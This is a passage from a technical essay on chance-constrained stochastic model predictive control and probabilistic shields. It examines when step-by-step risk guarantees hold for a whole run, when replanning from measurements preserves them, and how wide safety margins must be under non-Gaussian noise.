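Simulation avoids these approximations. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, simulate many complete runs and count the collisions. They find that the sum and product formulas can be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. But estimating a 2% risk to within a tenth of its value takes about 5,000 runs, and estimating a risk of one in 10,000 that precisely takes about a million. Janson and colleagues need fewer runs because they make collisions more frequent in the simulations than in reality, then correct for the difference. The version of their method that is fast enough to use while driving assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

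### The risk now and the risk at the start

Suppose the planned line runs 0.70 m right of centre, the furthest that the 99% band of ±0.30 m allows. At the start, the chance that the car will be over the right-hand edge at a given later step is about 0.45%, which is below 1%. That figure averages over everything that could happen before that step. If the error at the previous step is zero, the chance is about one in a billion, because only a push of six standard deviations would put the car over the edge. If the previous error is 0.28 m, steering reduces the expected error only to 0.252 m, so a push of less than 5 cm is enough and the risk at the next step is 17%.

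None of this breaks the guarantee, because errors of 0.28 m or more to the right are rare enough to keep the average at 0.45%. Wang and Gros make the same point about whole runs. They define the remaining mission-wide probability of safety as the chance of completing the run without failure from the current state, and observe that a policy that meets its target at the start does not guarantee any particular value of this probability later. They prove only that its average across runs stays at or above the target, if runs that have already failed count as zero.

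Suppose 1,000 cars each start a run with a 98% chance of finishing it cleanly. Halfway through, 10 have failed, 40 are in a bad position with an 80% chance of finishing cleanly, and the other 950 have a 99.8% chance each. The expected number of clean runs is still about 980. A fleet manager can plan with the 98%, but someone supervising one of the 40 cars faces a 20% risk, and a display that shows "98% safe" in every car would hide it. An operator who has to decide whether to stop a run needs the risk recomputed from the measured state. Showing that the original guarantee was false would take too many failures over many runs, not a 20% risk on one of them.

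Wang and Gros use the average to design a replanning rule. At each step, the new plan must preserve at least a fraction $\gamma_k$ of the clean-finish probability that the old plan would have from the current state. If the first plan has a clean-run probability of $S_0$, the run as driven has a probability of at least

$$S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

Keeping the old plan always satisfies the rule. If a bad draw leaves that plan with only an 80% chance of finishing without a violation, a new plan needs about an 80% chance too. The risk doesn't have to return to 2%, which may be impossible. At every step, the method has to plan to the end of the mission and estimate the remaining probability of finishing without a violation. Wang and Gros demonstrate it on a linear system using sampled disturbances.

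### The forecast and the drive

At every step, the planner forecasts what will happen if the car carries out the current plan to the end. But the planner replaces that plan one step later, so a chance constraint on the forecast applies partly to a trajectory the car will not follow.

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives the example of a system whose disturbances are strongly correlated in time. Across many runs, the trajectories the system actually follows meet the limit with the required probability, but a forecast made partway through a run does not. Requiring every forecast to do so would make the controller too cautious and often leave it without a feasible plan.

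If a planner could keep the risk at the next step below 1% from every state the car reached, the risk at each step, as calculated from the start, would also be below 1%, because it is an average of those one-step risks. But some states make this impossible. If a gust has thrown the car to 1.25 m from the centre and the steering can shift it by at most 0.2 m in one step, no action can give it a 99% chance of being back on the road at the next step.

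Hewing and colleagues instead impose the constraint on probabilities conditioned on the initial state. Like the 2019 safety layer, they carry the nominal state over from the previous plan, so the band computed at the start remains valid for the car's actual trajectory.

### A solvable problem and a safe car

Hewing and colleagues prove in separate theorems that a plan will always exist and that the car will meet its chance constraints. The first proof concerns the nominal state, which the computer calculates. The second also assumes that the error behaves as the engineer modeled it, so a wrong model can invalidate the safety guarantee even though a plan always exists.

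This happened in their simulated test. A controller had to move a mass from rest to a target position and hold it there, while keeping its speed below a limit with at least 80% probability at each step. The planner's model assumed an actuator five times as strong as the real one. A feasible plan still existed at every step, because the planner used the same wrong model to update the nominal state. But the highest violation rate at any step, over 1,000 runs, rose from 8.0% to 19.8%, almost the full 20% allowed. In a version that ignored the measured state when choosing a plan, it rose from 10.3% to 21.7%. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points, so 21.7% is only weak evidence that the true rate exceeded 20%, but the increase from 10.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

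A log showing that the solver succeeded at every step is therefore poor evidence of safety. Hewing and colleagues found that penalizing predicted violations of the tightened limits lowered the rate from 19.8% to 11.3%. The penalty is part of the cost function, so both theorems still hold when the model is correct.

### How far past the limit

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its size. A car that is 1 cm over the edge of the road 1% of the time satisfies the same constraint as one that is 5 m over it 1% of the time. This matters a great deal when errors are heavy-tailed, because the violations can be very large.

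Conditional value at risk measures the size. Let $Y$ be a quantity that should stay small, such as the distance to the right of the planned line, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted violation probability. The value at risk is the quantile that $Y$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\alpha}(Y) = \inf\{t : \Pr(Y \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Requiring this quantile to be at most $d$ is the same as imposing the chance constraint $\Pr(Y \le d) \ge 1-\alpha$. The conditional value at risk averages the quantiles over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

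$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(Y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_{1-\gamma}(Y)\,d\gamma.$$

For a continuous distribution, this is the average of $Y$ in the cases where it exceeds the quantile.

For a zero-mean Gaussian at 1%, the quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the tail mean is 2.67, so a typical violation is only slightly beyond the limit. For a power tail of index 2, the probability of exceeding $t$ falls as $1/t^2$, so the quantile at level $\gamma$ is proportional to $\gamma^{-1/2}$. Averaging this quantile over $\gamma$ from 0 to $\alpha$ gives a tail mean of exactly twice the quantile at $\alpha$. The ratio stays at two however small the engineer makes $\alpha$, whereas for a Gaussian it approaches one.

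In the running example, the Gaussian error exceeds 0.27 m to the right 1% of the time, and averages 0.31 m when it does. An error with the same 99% quantile but a power tail of index 2 averages 0.53 m when it exceeds 0.27 m. A 1% chance constraint requires the same margin for both. A limit on conditional value at risk at the same level would require the planned line to stay 0.31 m from the edge for the Gaussian error and 0.53 m for the power-tailed one.

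Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, show that stochastic MPC can enforce such limits on the car as driven. They use the same split into a nominal state and an error that the planner can't influence. Their risk measure $\rho$ depends only on the distribution and must satisfy two further conditions: adding a constant to the outcome adds the same constant to the risk, and making the outcome worse in every case can't reduce the risk. Conditional value at risk satisfies both. If the planner keeps the nominal value $z$ below $d - \rho(e)$, then

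$$\rho(z + e) \le d - \rho(e) + \rho(e) = d.$$

This holds at every step, even though $z$ depends on past disturbances. The shifted-plan argument still works, so if a feasible plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. Neither proof relies on Gaussian noise or on the planner's cost function, so the constraints should also work in a safety layer that minimises the distance to a learned policy's action.

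The difficulty is computing $\rho(e)$. Schießl and colleagues give exact formulas for Gaussian errors and suggest sampling or an upper bound for other distributions. With some heavy tails, no tightening is enough: the Cauchy disturbances described earlier allowed a 98% band of ±0.95 m, but their conditional value at risk is infinite, so a limit on it can't be satisfied. Schießl and colleagues simulated a voltage converter under Gaussian noise, and the constraints held across 15,000 runs for all four measures they tried. The simulation gives little information about rare events, however, because it used a level of 0.6, which makes the "tail" the worst 40% of outcomes.

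Conditional value at risk is still an average, so at a level of 1%, a 100 m excursion that happens once in a million steps adds just 1 cm to it. The constraint also applies at each step separately and from the start of the run, so the distinctions about time still matter.

### When does a step-by-step shield protect the whole run?

The same question arises for shields, which work on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state with any probability, if a safe alternative exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that checking actions one at a time is enough when complete safety is possible and no risk is acceptable. The classical shield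 then makes every policy safe for the whole run and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

Blocking every action with some risk may leave a machine with few options, so engineers also use δ-shields. These compare the lowest risk still achievable after an action with the lowest achievable from the current state, and block the action if the ratio is too high. An example in Heck and colleagues shows how this can fail to limit risk over a whole run. A machine can take two optional shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of failure, before a final hazard with an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking a shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A δ-shield that allows the first shortcut also allows the second, because the ratio is the same. A policy that takes both fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%. With 20 shortcuts, the shield would still allow each one, and the probability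 of failure would reach 89% if the policy took them all.

If the limit for the run is 20%, the machine can take one shortcut but not both. It may take the second only if it skipped the first, so the shield needs memory. Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield fails even a weak version of safety.

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the machine to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that causes certain failure, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always fails. When the policy proposes the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows the action in both rooms therefore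 permits certain failure, while one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that was safe enough. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone.

A shield designer therefore has to choose between keeping the whole-run guarantee and allowing every safe policy. The optimistic shield in Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on the branches the machine did not take. It never blocks a safe policy, but it would allow the fatal action in both rooms. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches and blocks the fatal action in both rooms. Saturated shields fall between the two. They divide the permitted risk among the branches in advance, for instance by allowing the fatal action on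 the left and never on the right. They keep the whole-run guarantee, but allowing any further policy would break it.

Heck and colleagues build shields that approach this ideal by adding recorded decisions one at a time and checking the total risk after each addition. If the shield updates during a run, it may add the fatal action for the left room on one run and for the right room on another. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but a policy that always chooses the fatal action will fail on every run. Updating the shield only between runs avoids this.

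Heck and colleagues tested both the ratio-based δ-shield and an additive version, which limits the increase in risk instead. In every task, some policy could avoid all risk, so the ratio-based shield blocked every risky action, just as the classical shield does. The additive shield often blocked either as much as the classical shield or nothing at all. On a power-management task with a 1% limit, one agent reached a bad state 47.9% of the time, with or without the additive shield. A shield built from recorded decisions reduced this to 1.0%. On a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, the additive shield again blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 24.0%. The shield built from recorded decisions held the risk at 20.0% and allowed 65.6% of the proposed actions, compared with 20.7% for the classical shield. These results require a complete and correct model of the transition probabilities. The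 largest model had about 87,000 states, while a grid of 50 points on each of three variables has 125,000.

The linear safety layer can provide a guarantee for a whole run without recording the policy's choices, because the policy doesn't influence the error. If a band contains the entire error path with 98% probability, every policy has at least a 98% chance of a run without violations. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) builds such bands from recorded disturbances. However, the layer also interferes with policies that were already safe enough. It keeps the planned line away from the edge on every run, even when the policy would approach the edge so rarely that its total risk without any margin would be below 2%.

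## When does replanning from the measured state keep the guarantee?

The linear safety layer keeps its guarantee by never restarting the planned line at the car's measured position. Many engineers would rather restart it, a practice called direct feedback, so that the plan can use the latest measurements. In the running example, the line must stay within 0.70 m of the road's centre. Suppose the line is at 0.70 m, a gust has pushed the car back to 0.50 m, and the policy proposes moving 15 cm to the right. Without a restart, the line can't move further right and the feedback adds 2 cm, so the layer cuts the move to 2 cm, although the car has half a metre of road left. If the layer restarts the line at 0.50 m, the policy's action passes unchanged.

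A planner can't always restart from the measured state, though. If a gust pushes the car to 0.75 m, the car is still on the road, but no plan that starts there respects the 0.70 m limit. A wider margin doesn't remove the problem. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State Optimization* (Schlüter and Allgöwer, 2022) points out that unbounded noise can carry the state anywhere, so some measured states will always be infeasible starting points.

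### The conditional reset

Hewing and Zeilinger proposed a compromise in 2018. At each step the planner tries the measured state, and it continues the old plan only if that fails:

$$z(k) = \begin{cases} x(k) & \text{if the planning problem has a solution from } x(k),\\ z_1(k-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_1(k-1)$ is the position the previous plan predicted for the present step. The shifted old plan is always available from that position, so the planning problem stays solvable however large the disturbance. In a simulation with occasional shocks that the model didn't include, this rule kept the state within its limit in 72% of the steps just after a shock. An earlier rule, which also required a lower objective value before resetting, did so in 32%.

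Conditional resets make the chance constraint hard to guarantee because the noise determines at which steps the error drops to zero, whereas without resets no plan can influence the error. At the moment of a reset, the forecast still meets its chance constraints for noise of any shape, because the reachable set is computed for an error that starts from zero. But the forecast doesn't account for the planner possibly resetting again at the next step.

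Hewing and Zeilinger prove that the resets do no harm under two conditions. The disturbance must be unimodal in a strict sense that includes symmetry about zero, and the band $R$ must be convex and symmetric about zero. Then, for every step $k$,

$$\Pr(e(k) \in R) \;\ge\; \Pr(e_k \in R),$$

where $e(k)$ is the error of the car as driven, with resets, and $e_k$ is the error predicted at the start for a car that never resets. A band that holds the predicted error 98% of the time therefore holds the real one at least as often. The planned line is inside the tightened limits at every step, whether or not it has just been reset, so the car satisfies its chance constraint.

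### Why an extra shift can only hurt

The proof rests on a lemma about adding one random quantity to another. Let $w$ have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, let $s$ be any random shift independent of $w$, and let $R$ be convex and symmetric. Then

$$\Pr(w \in R) \;\ge\; \Pr(w + s \in R).$$

In one dimension, sliding a window away from the centre of a bell curve reduces the probability inside it, because the window loses a strip near the peak and gains an equally wide strip further out, where the curve is lower. In the running example, the long-run Gaussian error falls inside ±0.27 m about 98% of the time. Shifting the error by 0.15 m in either direction lowers that to 85%.

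With several state variables, the theorem uses a more careful definition of "single peak", called central convex unimodality. A distribution qualifies if it is a mixture of uniform distributions, each over a convex body symmetric about zero, or a limit of such mixtures. For example, stacking flat slabs of different widths on a common centre can build a bell curve. Two symmetric convex shapes overlap most when their centres coincide, so the lemma holds for each slab and therefore for the whole stack. Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t noise all qualify, as does uniform noise over a symmetric convex region. The heavy tails of Student's t make the band wider but don't affect this argument.

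The theorem follows by adding resets one at a time. Fix a step $k$, and compare two planners that face the same noise and make the same resets before step $j$. At step $j$, the rule calls for a reset. One planner carries it out and continues with an error of zero, while the other keeps its error $d$. Neither resets again. For a car whose feedback multiplies the error by 0.9 at each step, their errors at step $k$ are

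$$n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{\,k-j}\,d + n,$$

where $n$ is the accumulated effect of the disturbances after step $j$. By the lemma, $n$ is in the band at least as often as the shifted version. Carrying out one more reset therefore can't lower the probability, and repeating the comparison for every step up to $k$ leads from the planner that never resets to the real one.

Sums of central convex unimodal disturbances are also central convex unimodal, so $n$ has the shape the lemma requires. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so neither $d$ nor the decision to reset carries any information about $n$. The feedback gain is fixed in advance because a gain that depended on earlier disturbances would make $n$ depend on them too. Only the lemma requires the band to be symmetric and convex.

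The argument doesn't restrict the shape of the old error $d$, which matters because selective resets can distort it badly. It also doesn't depend on the planner's cost or its reason for resetting, as long as the decision to reset uses only past information. By the same reasoning as for the 2019 safety layer, the guarantee should carry over to a layer whose cost is the distance from a learned policy's action, however the policy behaves. Hewing and Zeilinger don't discuss that case.

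### When the noise has two peaks

Suppose that the disturbance is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the feedback multiplies the error by 0.8 at each step, and the band is [−0.5, 0.5]. After one step the error is ±1, so it is never inside the band. After two steps it is one of

$$0.8 + 1 = 1.8,\quad 0.8 - 1 = -0.2,\quad -0.8 + 1 = 0.2,\quad -0.8 - 1 = -1.8,$$

all equally likely, and it is inside the band half the time. An independent shift has raised the probability from 0 to 1/2, which the lemma says can't happen. The noise is perfectly symmetric. It fails because it has no mass near the centre, so a shift can move one of its peaks into the window.

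The failure also removes a shortcut in computing the band. For unimodal noise, the lemma implies that a symmetric convex band containing 98% of the probability in the long run contains at least 98% at every earlier step, so an engineer needs to compute only the long-run distribution. With the two-peaked noise, the probability is 0 at step one, 1/2 at step two and 1/4 at step three, so an engineer has to check a band for such noise at every step.

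### When the noise leans to one side

A failure of the lemma doesn't by itself show that a real planner violates its guarantee. To show that, we use a disturbance of −1.25 m with probability 0.2, zero with probability 0.3 and +0.5 m with probability 0.5. Its mean is zero, since 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5 × 0.5. These disturbances are far too large for a real car, but they keep the arithmetic short. The feedback factor is 0.9, the band is ±1 m, and the run lasts two steps.

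After one step, only the −1.25 m push puts the predicted error outside the band, so the error is inside with probability 0.80. After two steps, the probability is 0.84. Computing the band this way guarantees a probability of at least 0.80 at each step.

Now suppose the planned line runs 1 m from the left edge of the road, as close as the tightening permits, and the right edge is far away. The planner is set to keep as far left as it can, and the steering can return the line to that position within one step. If the first push is zero or to the right, the measured position is a feasible start and the planner resets. If the push is −1.25 m, the car is already off the road, so no feasible plan starts there and the planner continues the old one.

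| First push | Probability | Chance of being in the band at step two, never resetting | Same chance with conditional resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 m | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| +0.5 m | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Overall | | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The whole loss comes from the +0.5 m push. A car that keeps this error still has 0.45 m of it one step later, enough to absorb even a −1.25 m push. The planner that resets treats the half metre as room to move left, steers the line back to its limit and gives the cushion away. After a −1.25 m push, where a reset to zero would have helped, none is possible. The rule thus removes the helpful errors and keeps the harmful ones, and a promised 80% becomes 74%. (The run has to stop at two steps because by step three even the predicted error is in the band only about 72% of the time.)

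With Gaussian noise, the planner also resets after lucky gusts and can't reset after very unlucky ones. This selection does no harm here because a leftover error in either direction makes the car more likely to leave the symmetric band later, so removing the error never increases that risk.

A failed assumption can lead to a violation but doesn't always. Suppose the noise is the same lopsided noise, but the line runs at its limit on the right-hand side of the road. The +0.5 m push then prevents the reset, the −1.25 m push allows it, and the probability of being in the band at step two rises to 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. On the rutted road described earlier, where every push is 5 cm to the left or right, no pattern of resets can take the error beyond ±0.5 m. Both disturbances break the theorem's conditions, but whether this causes a violation depends on which edge the car is near and how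 wide the band is.

### A shorter proof that doesn't work

Many papers on stochastic MPC with resets have relied on a simpler argument. Every step of a run has a most recent reset before it, and at that reset the plan met its chance constraints for all later steps. Averaging over the possible times of the last reset should then give the required probability without any condition on the noise.

Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, explain the mistake. If the last reset happened at step $i$, every later attempt to reset failed, and attempts fail when the disturbances have been bad. In the lopsided example, under the plan made at the start, the chance of being in the band at step two is 84%. But if the start is still the most recent reset at step two, the first push must have been −1.25 m, and the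 chance is only 50%. Köhler and Zeilinger find this mistaken argument in a published proof by Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, who were then preparing a correction that uses the unimodality tools instead.

### One-sided bands in simulation

The theorem's requirement that the band be symmetric matters even when the noise is Gaussian. Many limits are one-sided. For example, an error to the right doesn't endanger a car near the left edge. The natural band for such a limit contains every error above some negative threshold and needs a smaller margin than a symmetric band, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it is one-sided.

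Hewing and Zeilinger tested an earlier reset scheme, by Farina and colleagues, that uses one-sided bands. A simulated mass started at position 6 and had to return to zero under Gaussian noise, with its velocity above −1.2. The scheme was designed to keep the velocity within this limit with 80% probability in each forecast. Over 500 runs, the velocity met the limit in 76.62% of the first ten steps. The sampling error is between about 0.6 percentage points, if steps in the same run are independent, and about 1.8 points, if each run meets the limit at every step or at none. The shortfall would be beyond doubt at the lower figure, but the evidence for it would be much weaker at the higher one. The scheme also recalculates its margins from zero error after each reset, so the one-sided bands may not explain the whole shortfall.

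It did better on the two-sided version of the limit. The velocity stayed between −1.2 and 1.2 in 71.52% of steps, above the required 60%, although no theorem guaranteed this. Hewing and Zeilinger's own scheme, with a symmetric band, reached 74.9%.

A smaller example in Köhler and Zeilinger isolates the effect of the band. The state follows $x(k+1) = 0.75\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$ with standard Gaussian noise, and it must stay above −2 with a probability of 81.4%. The cost rewards low inputs, so the planner always steers towards the limit. A symmetric band needs a margin of 2, while a one-sided band needs only about 1.35. With one-sided bands, the planners that reset failed to meet the constraint in simulation. The reason is visible in the error recursion. The planner resets whenever the error is positive, so only negative errors carry over:

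$$e(k+1) = 0.75\,\min(e(k),\,0) + w(k).$$

Solving this recursion numerically gives a long-run violation rate of roughly 28%, while the constraint allows 18.6%. Unlike the failure in the two-step example, this one persists for as long as the system runs, and it occurs even though the noise is neither heavy-tailed nor multimodal. The symmetric band's wider margin lowers the rate to about 14%.

### Keeping the measurement out of the constraints

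The safest remedy is never to reset. Hewing and colleagues developed this idea, called indirect feedback, into a general form of stochastic MPC. As in the 2019 safety layer, the measurement affects the plan only through the cost function. With indirect feedback, the planner predicts the real car's motion from its measured state and chooses, from the lines the constraints allow, the one that minimizes the cost of that motion.

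The proof again needs no particular shape of noise, and it allows one-sided bands. It also tolerates disturbances that are correlated in time, which the theorem about resets excludes. In the running example, suppose that successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9, that the correlation dies away geometrically, and that the standard deviation is still 0.05 m. The long-run standard deviation of the error is then

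$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9\times 0.9}{1 - 0.9\times 0.9}} \approx 0.35 \text{ m},$$

three times its value for independent pushes. For Gaussian noise the 98% band grows from ±0.27 m to ±0.82 m. That is a heavy loss of room, but the guarantee still holds with the wider band. A reset, by contrast, would clear the present error without clearing its cause: after a push to the left, the next push is likely to be to the left as well.

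Hewing and colleagues apply this to heating a four-room building, where one cold hour outside is usually followed by another. The room temperatures must stay between 20 and 23.5 °C with 90% probability. The margins vary over time with the forecast uncertainty, which leaves more of the temperature range usable than a single worst-case margin would. They illustrate the method on one simulated stretch of weather and don't report a violation rate.

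Indirect feedback reacts less strongly to measurements, but this makes little difference when the model is right. In the earlier simulated test with a moving mass, the average cost was 7.76 with indirect feedback and 7.71 with conditional resets, against 10.41 for a planner that ignored the measurement. When the actuator was weaker than the model assumed, resets kept the highest violation rate at any step to 11.0%, compared with 19.8% for indirect feedback, but their average cost was 60% higher. Adding the penalty on predicted violations to indirect feedback lowered its rate to 11.3%, at an average cost a fifth below that of resets. For this system, an engineer could therefore get most of the benefit of resetting without its assumptions about the noise.

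A reset also assumes that the sensors are exact. If the planner restarts the line at an estimate that is 10 cm off, the car starts 10 cm from the line. *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues, 2022) combines indirect feedback with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The method tracks the estimation error alongside the distance between the car and the line. The two evolve together, independently of the plan, so an engineer can compute their joint distribution offline and widen the margins accordingly. The method assumes that both the disturbances and the sensor noise are Gaussian.

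### Moving the line part of the way

A planner could also start the line somewhere between the old plan and the measurement. Köhler and Zeilinger, and independently Schlüter and Allgöwer, let the optimiser choose the point:

$$z(k) = (1-\lambda)\,z_1(k-1) + \lambda\,x(k), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives indirect feedback, and $\lambda = 1$ gives a full reset. The old plan is always among the choices, so the problem stays solvable. The error is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ instead of vanishing, so the proof needs a graded form of the lemma: making a shift smaller can't lower the chance of staying in the band. This holds under the same conditions as before, with independent, symmetric, single-peaked noise and a symmetric convex band.

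Schlüter and Allgöwer restrict the plan's starting state to a straight line for two reasons. If the planner could choose any start within the 98% band around the measurement, a large enough disturbance would still leave no feasible start. If it could choose any start at all, it could always choose the target and plan to do nothing.

In 250,000 simulations of a voltage converter under Gaussian noise, with a 40% chance of violation allowed, the proposed planner violated the limit in 10.8% of cases. Its cost function value was 9.8% higher than that of a controller that ignored the limit. The 2018 rule, with the same cost function, violated the limit in 8.4% of cases, and its value was 13.0% higher. It kept switching between its two starting points, which made the state jitter near the limit, and it took 39% longer to compute on average because it sometimes has to solve the problem twice. Both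 violation rates are so far below 40% that the experiment provides little evidence of how close either planner could come to breaking its guarantee.

A stock-control example in Köhler and Zeilinger shows that resetting whenever possible can be worse than not planning. The order placed at each step had to stay within ±1 with about 81% probability. As a percentage of the cost under a simple feedback rule, the average cost was 82.0% with interpolation, 82.3% when the planner could choose between a full reset and none, 83.0% with indirect feedback, and 153% with the 2018 rule, which resets whenever possible. After a reset the error is zero, so the feedback term vanishes and only the planned input is left, which the tightening limits to ±0.25. The 2018 rule therefore kept losing the stronger feedback that the constraint allowed. Interpolation improved on indirect feedback by only one percentage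 point, which is a small gain given that its guarantee excludes all noise that is lopsided, multimodal or correlated.

A safety layer that can interpolate between the old line and the measurement will choose whichever starting point lets more of the policy's action through, because it minimises the distance from that action. If the line is at 0.60 m and the car at 0.75 m, starting from the old line permits a move of up to 8.5 cm to the right, and any step towards the measurement reduces this. If the line is at 0.70 m and the car at 0.50 m, starting from the measurement permits far more. With a policy that pushes towards the edge, the layer would therefore use the measurement when the car is farther from the edge than predicted and ignore it when the car is closer. The same selection broke the guarantee in the lopsided example. Under the theorem's conditions the guarantee still holds, but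 outside them the optimisation would favour the starting points that undermine it. Schlüter and Allgöwer suggest an optional penalty for starting away from the measurement, which would weaken this tendency but wouldn't restore the proof.

### Updating the promise

All these schemes fix the feedback gain in advance. A planner that also optimises the gain while driving can do better, because it can correct errors firmly near an edge and gently elsewhere. But the gain then depends on past disturbances, so the error is no longer independent of the plan and its distribution may not be unimodal. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the indirect-feedback proof and the proof for resets therefore no longer apply.

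Bartos and colleagues' method replans from the measured state at every step and adjusts the probability with which the new plan must satisfy the constraint. For each later step $t$, the planner computes the chance that the old plan would satisfy the constraint at $t$, given every disturbance so far, and the new plan must have at least that chance. The old plan meets this requirement by definition, so the planning problem always has a solution. The required chance can rise or fall during a run, but its average across runs never falls below the level promised at the start. The same is true of Wang and Gros's rule, which applies to whole missions rather than individual steps.

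In the lopsided example, this rule prevents the move that caused the failure. After a push of +0.5 m, the old plan is certain to be within its limit at step two. The new plan must be certain too, so the planner can't steer back to the left and accept 80%. After a push of zero, the new plan must have at least an 80% chance of being within the limit, and after a push of −1.25 m, at least 50%. These required probabilities average 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.84, the figure predicted at the start.

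Bartos and colleagues note that this argument holds for nonlinear systems and for independent, identically distributed disturbances, whatever their distribution. The probabilities are hard to compute at every step, so their practical algorithm assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise, for which each probability depends only on a mean and a variance. They leave sub-Gaussian noise and cases where only the noise variance is known to future work. If an unlucky disturbance makes the old plan's next action certain to break a constraint, the rule sets the required probability of satisfying that constraint to zero for that step. This removes the constraint even if a different action could have satisfied it. A safety layer would need another term to stop the policy from exploiting this.

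The algorithm was tested on heating a room that had to stay above 21 °C with 70% probability at each step. Over 5,000 runs, the share of runs above 21 °C was 69.4% at the worst step, or 69.7% with a looser condition on the end of the plan. The sampling error is about 0.65 percentage points, so both figures are consistent with 70%. A variant that combined indirect feedback with feedback optimised online, for which no proof exists, fell to 0% at its worst step. Replanning brought only a small gain in this case. The main algorithm's average cost was almost identical to that of a policy computed once at the start, and the looser version's was about 4% lower.

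## How wide must the safety margin be when errors are not Gaussian?

With or without resets, every guarantee needs an error band, which an engineer has to compute before the machine runs. An engineer who knows the exact distribution of the disturbances can compute the band numerically. More often, the engineer knows only a fact or two about the disturbances, such as their variance, and needs a band that works for every distribution consistent with those facts. The band gets wider as the engineer assumes less.

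### Four margins from one standard deviation

In the running example, the long-run error has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.115$ m, and the car has 1 m of clearance on each side. The margin is $\lambda\sigma$, where $\lambda$ must be large enough to keep $\Pr(|e| \ge \lambda\sigma)$ below the permitted risk at each step. For a Gaussian error and a risk of 2%, $\lambda = 2.33$ and the margin is 0.27 m.

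A weaker assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian, so that its tails fall at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. A zero-mean error $X$ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\tau^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(sX)] \le \exp(\tau^2 s^2/2) \quad \text{for every real } s.$$

The right-hand side is the exact value for a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. Applying Markov's inequality to $\exp(sX)$ turns this into a tail bound:

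$$\Pr(X \ge t) \le \exp(\tau^2 s^2/2 - st).$$

Setting $s = t/\tau^2$ gives the tightest bound, $\exp(-t^2/2\tau^2)$, and counting both tails doubles it. The variance proxy $\tau^2$ is never smaller than the variance. If the two are equal, the risk is at most $2\exp(-\lambda^2/2)$, and keeping this bound at 2% requires a margin of 0.35 m.

Suppose instead that the engineer knows the variance and knows that the error's distribution has a single peak. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then gives

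$$\Pr(|e| \ge \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{4}{9\lambda^2} \quad \text{for } \lambda \ge \sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.63,$$

and the margin at 2% is 0.54 m. With the variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality gives $1/\lambda^2$ and a margin of 0.81 m.

| What the engineer assumes | Risk 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.22 m | 0.27 m | 0.30 m | 0.38 m |
| Sub-Gaussian, proxy equal to the variance | 0.31 m | 0.35 m | 0.37 m | 0.45 m |
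| Single peak, known variance | 0.34 m | 0.54 m | 0.76 m | 2.42 m |
| Known variance only | 0.51 m | 0.81 m | 1.15 m | 3.63 m |

At a risk of 1%, the Chebyshev margin exceeds the 1 m available, so no plan exists. Knowing only the variance, we can't certify a risk below 1.3% per step. Assuming that the error distribution also has a single peak lowers that limit only to about 0.6%. Under the thin-tailed assumptions, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin by only 16 cm (Gaussian) or 14 cm (sub-Gaussian).

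If only the right-hand edge matters, Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, bounds the chance of an error of more than $\lambda\sigma$ to the right by $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. At 1%, this narrows the margin by less than a centimetre. Knowing that the error is symmetric narrows it much more, to 0.81 m, because a 1% risk on the right then corresponds to a 2% risk on both sides together.

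### Is so much room necessary?

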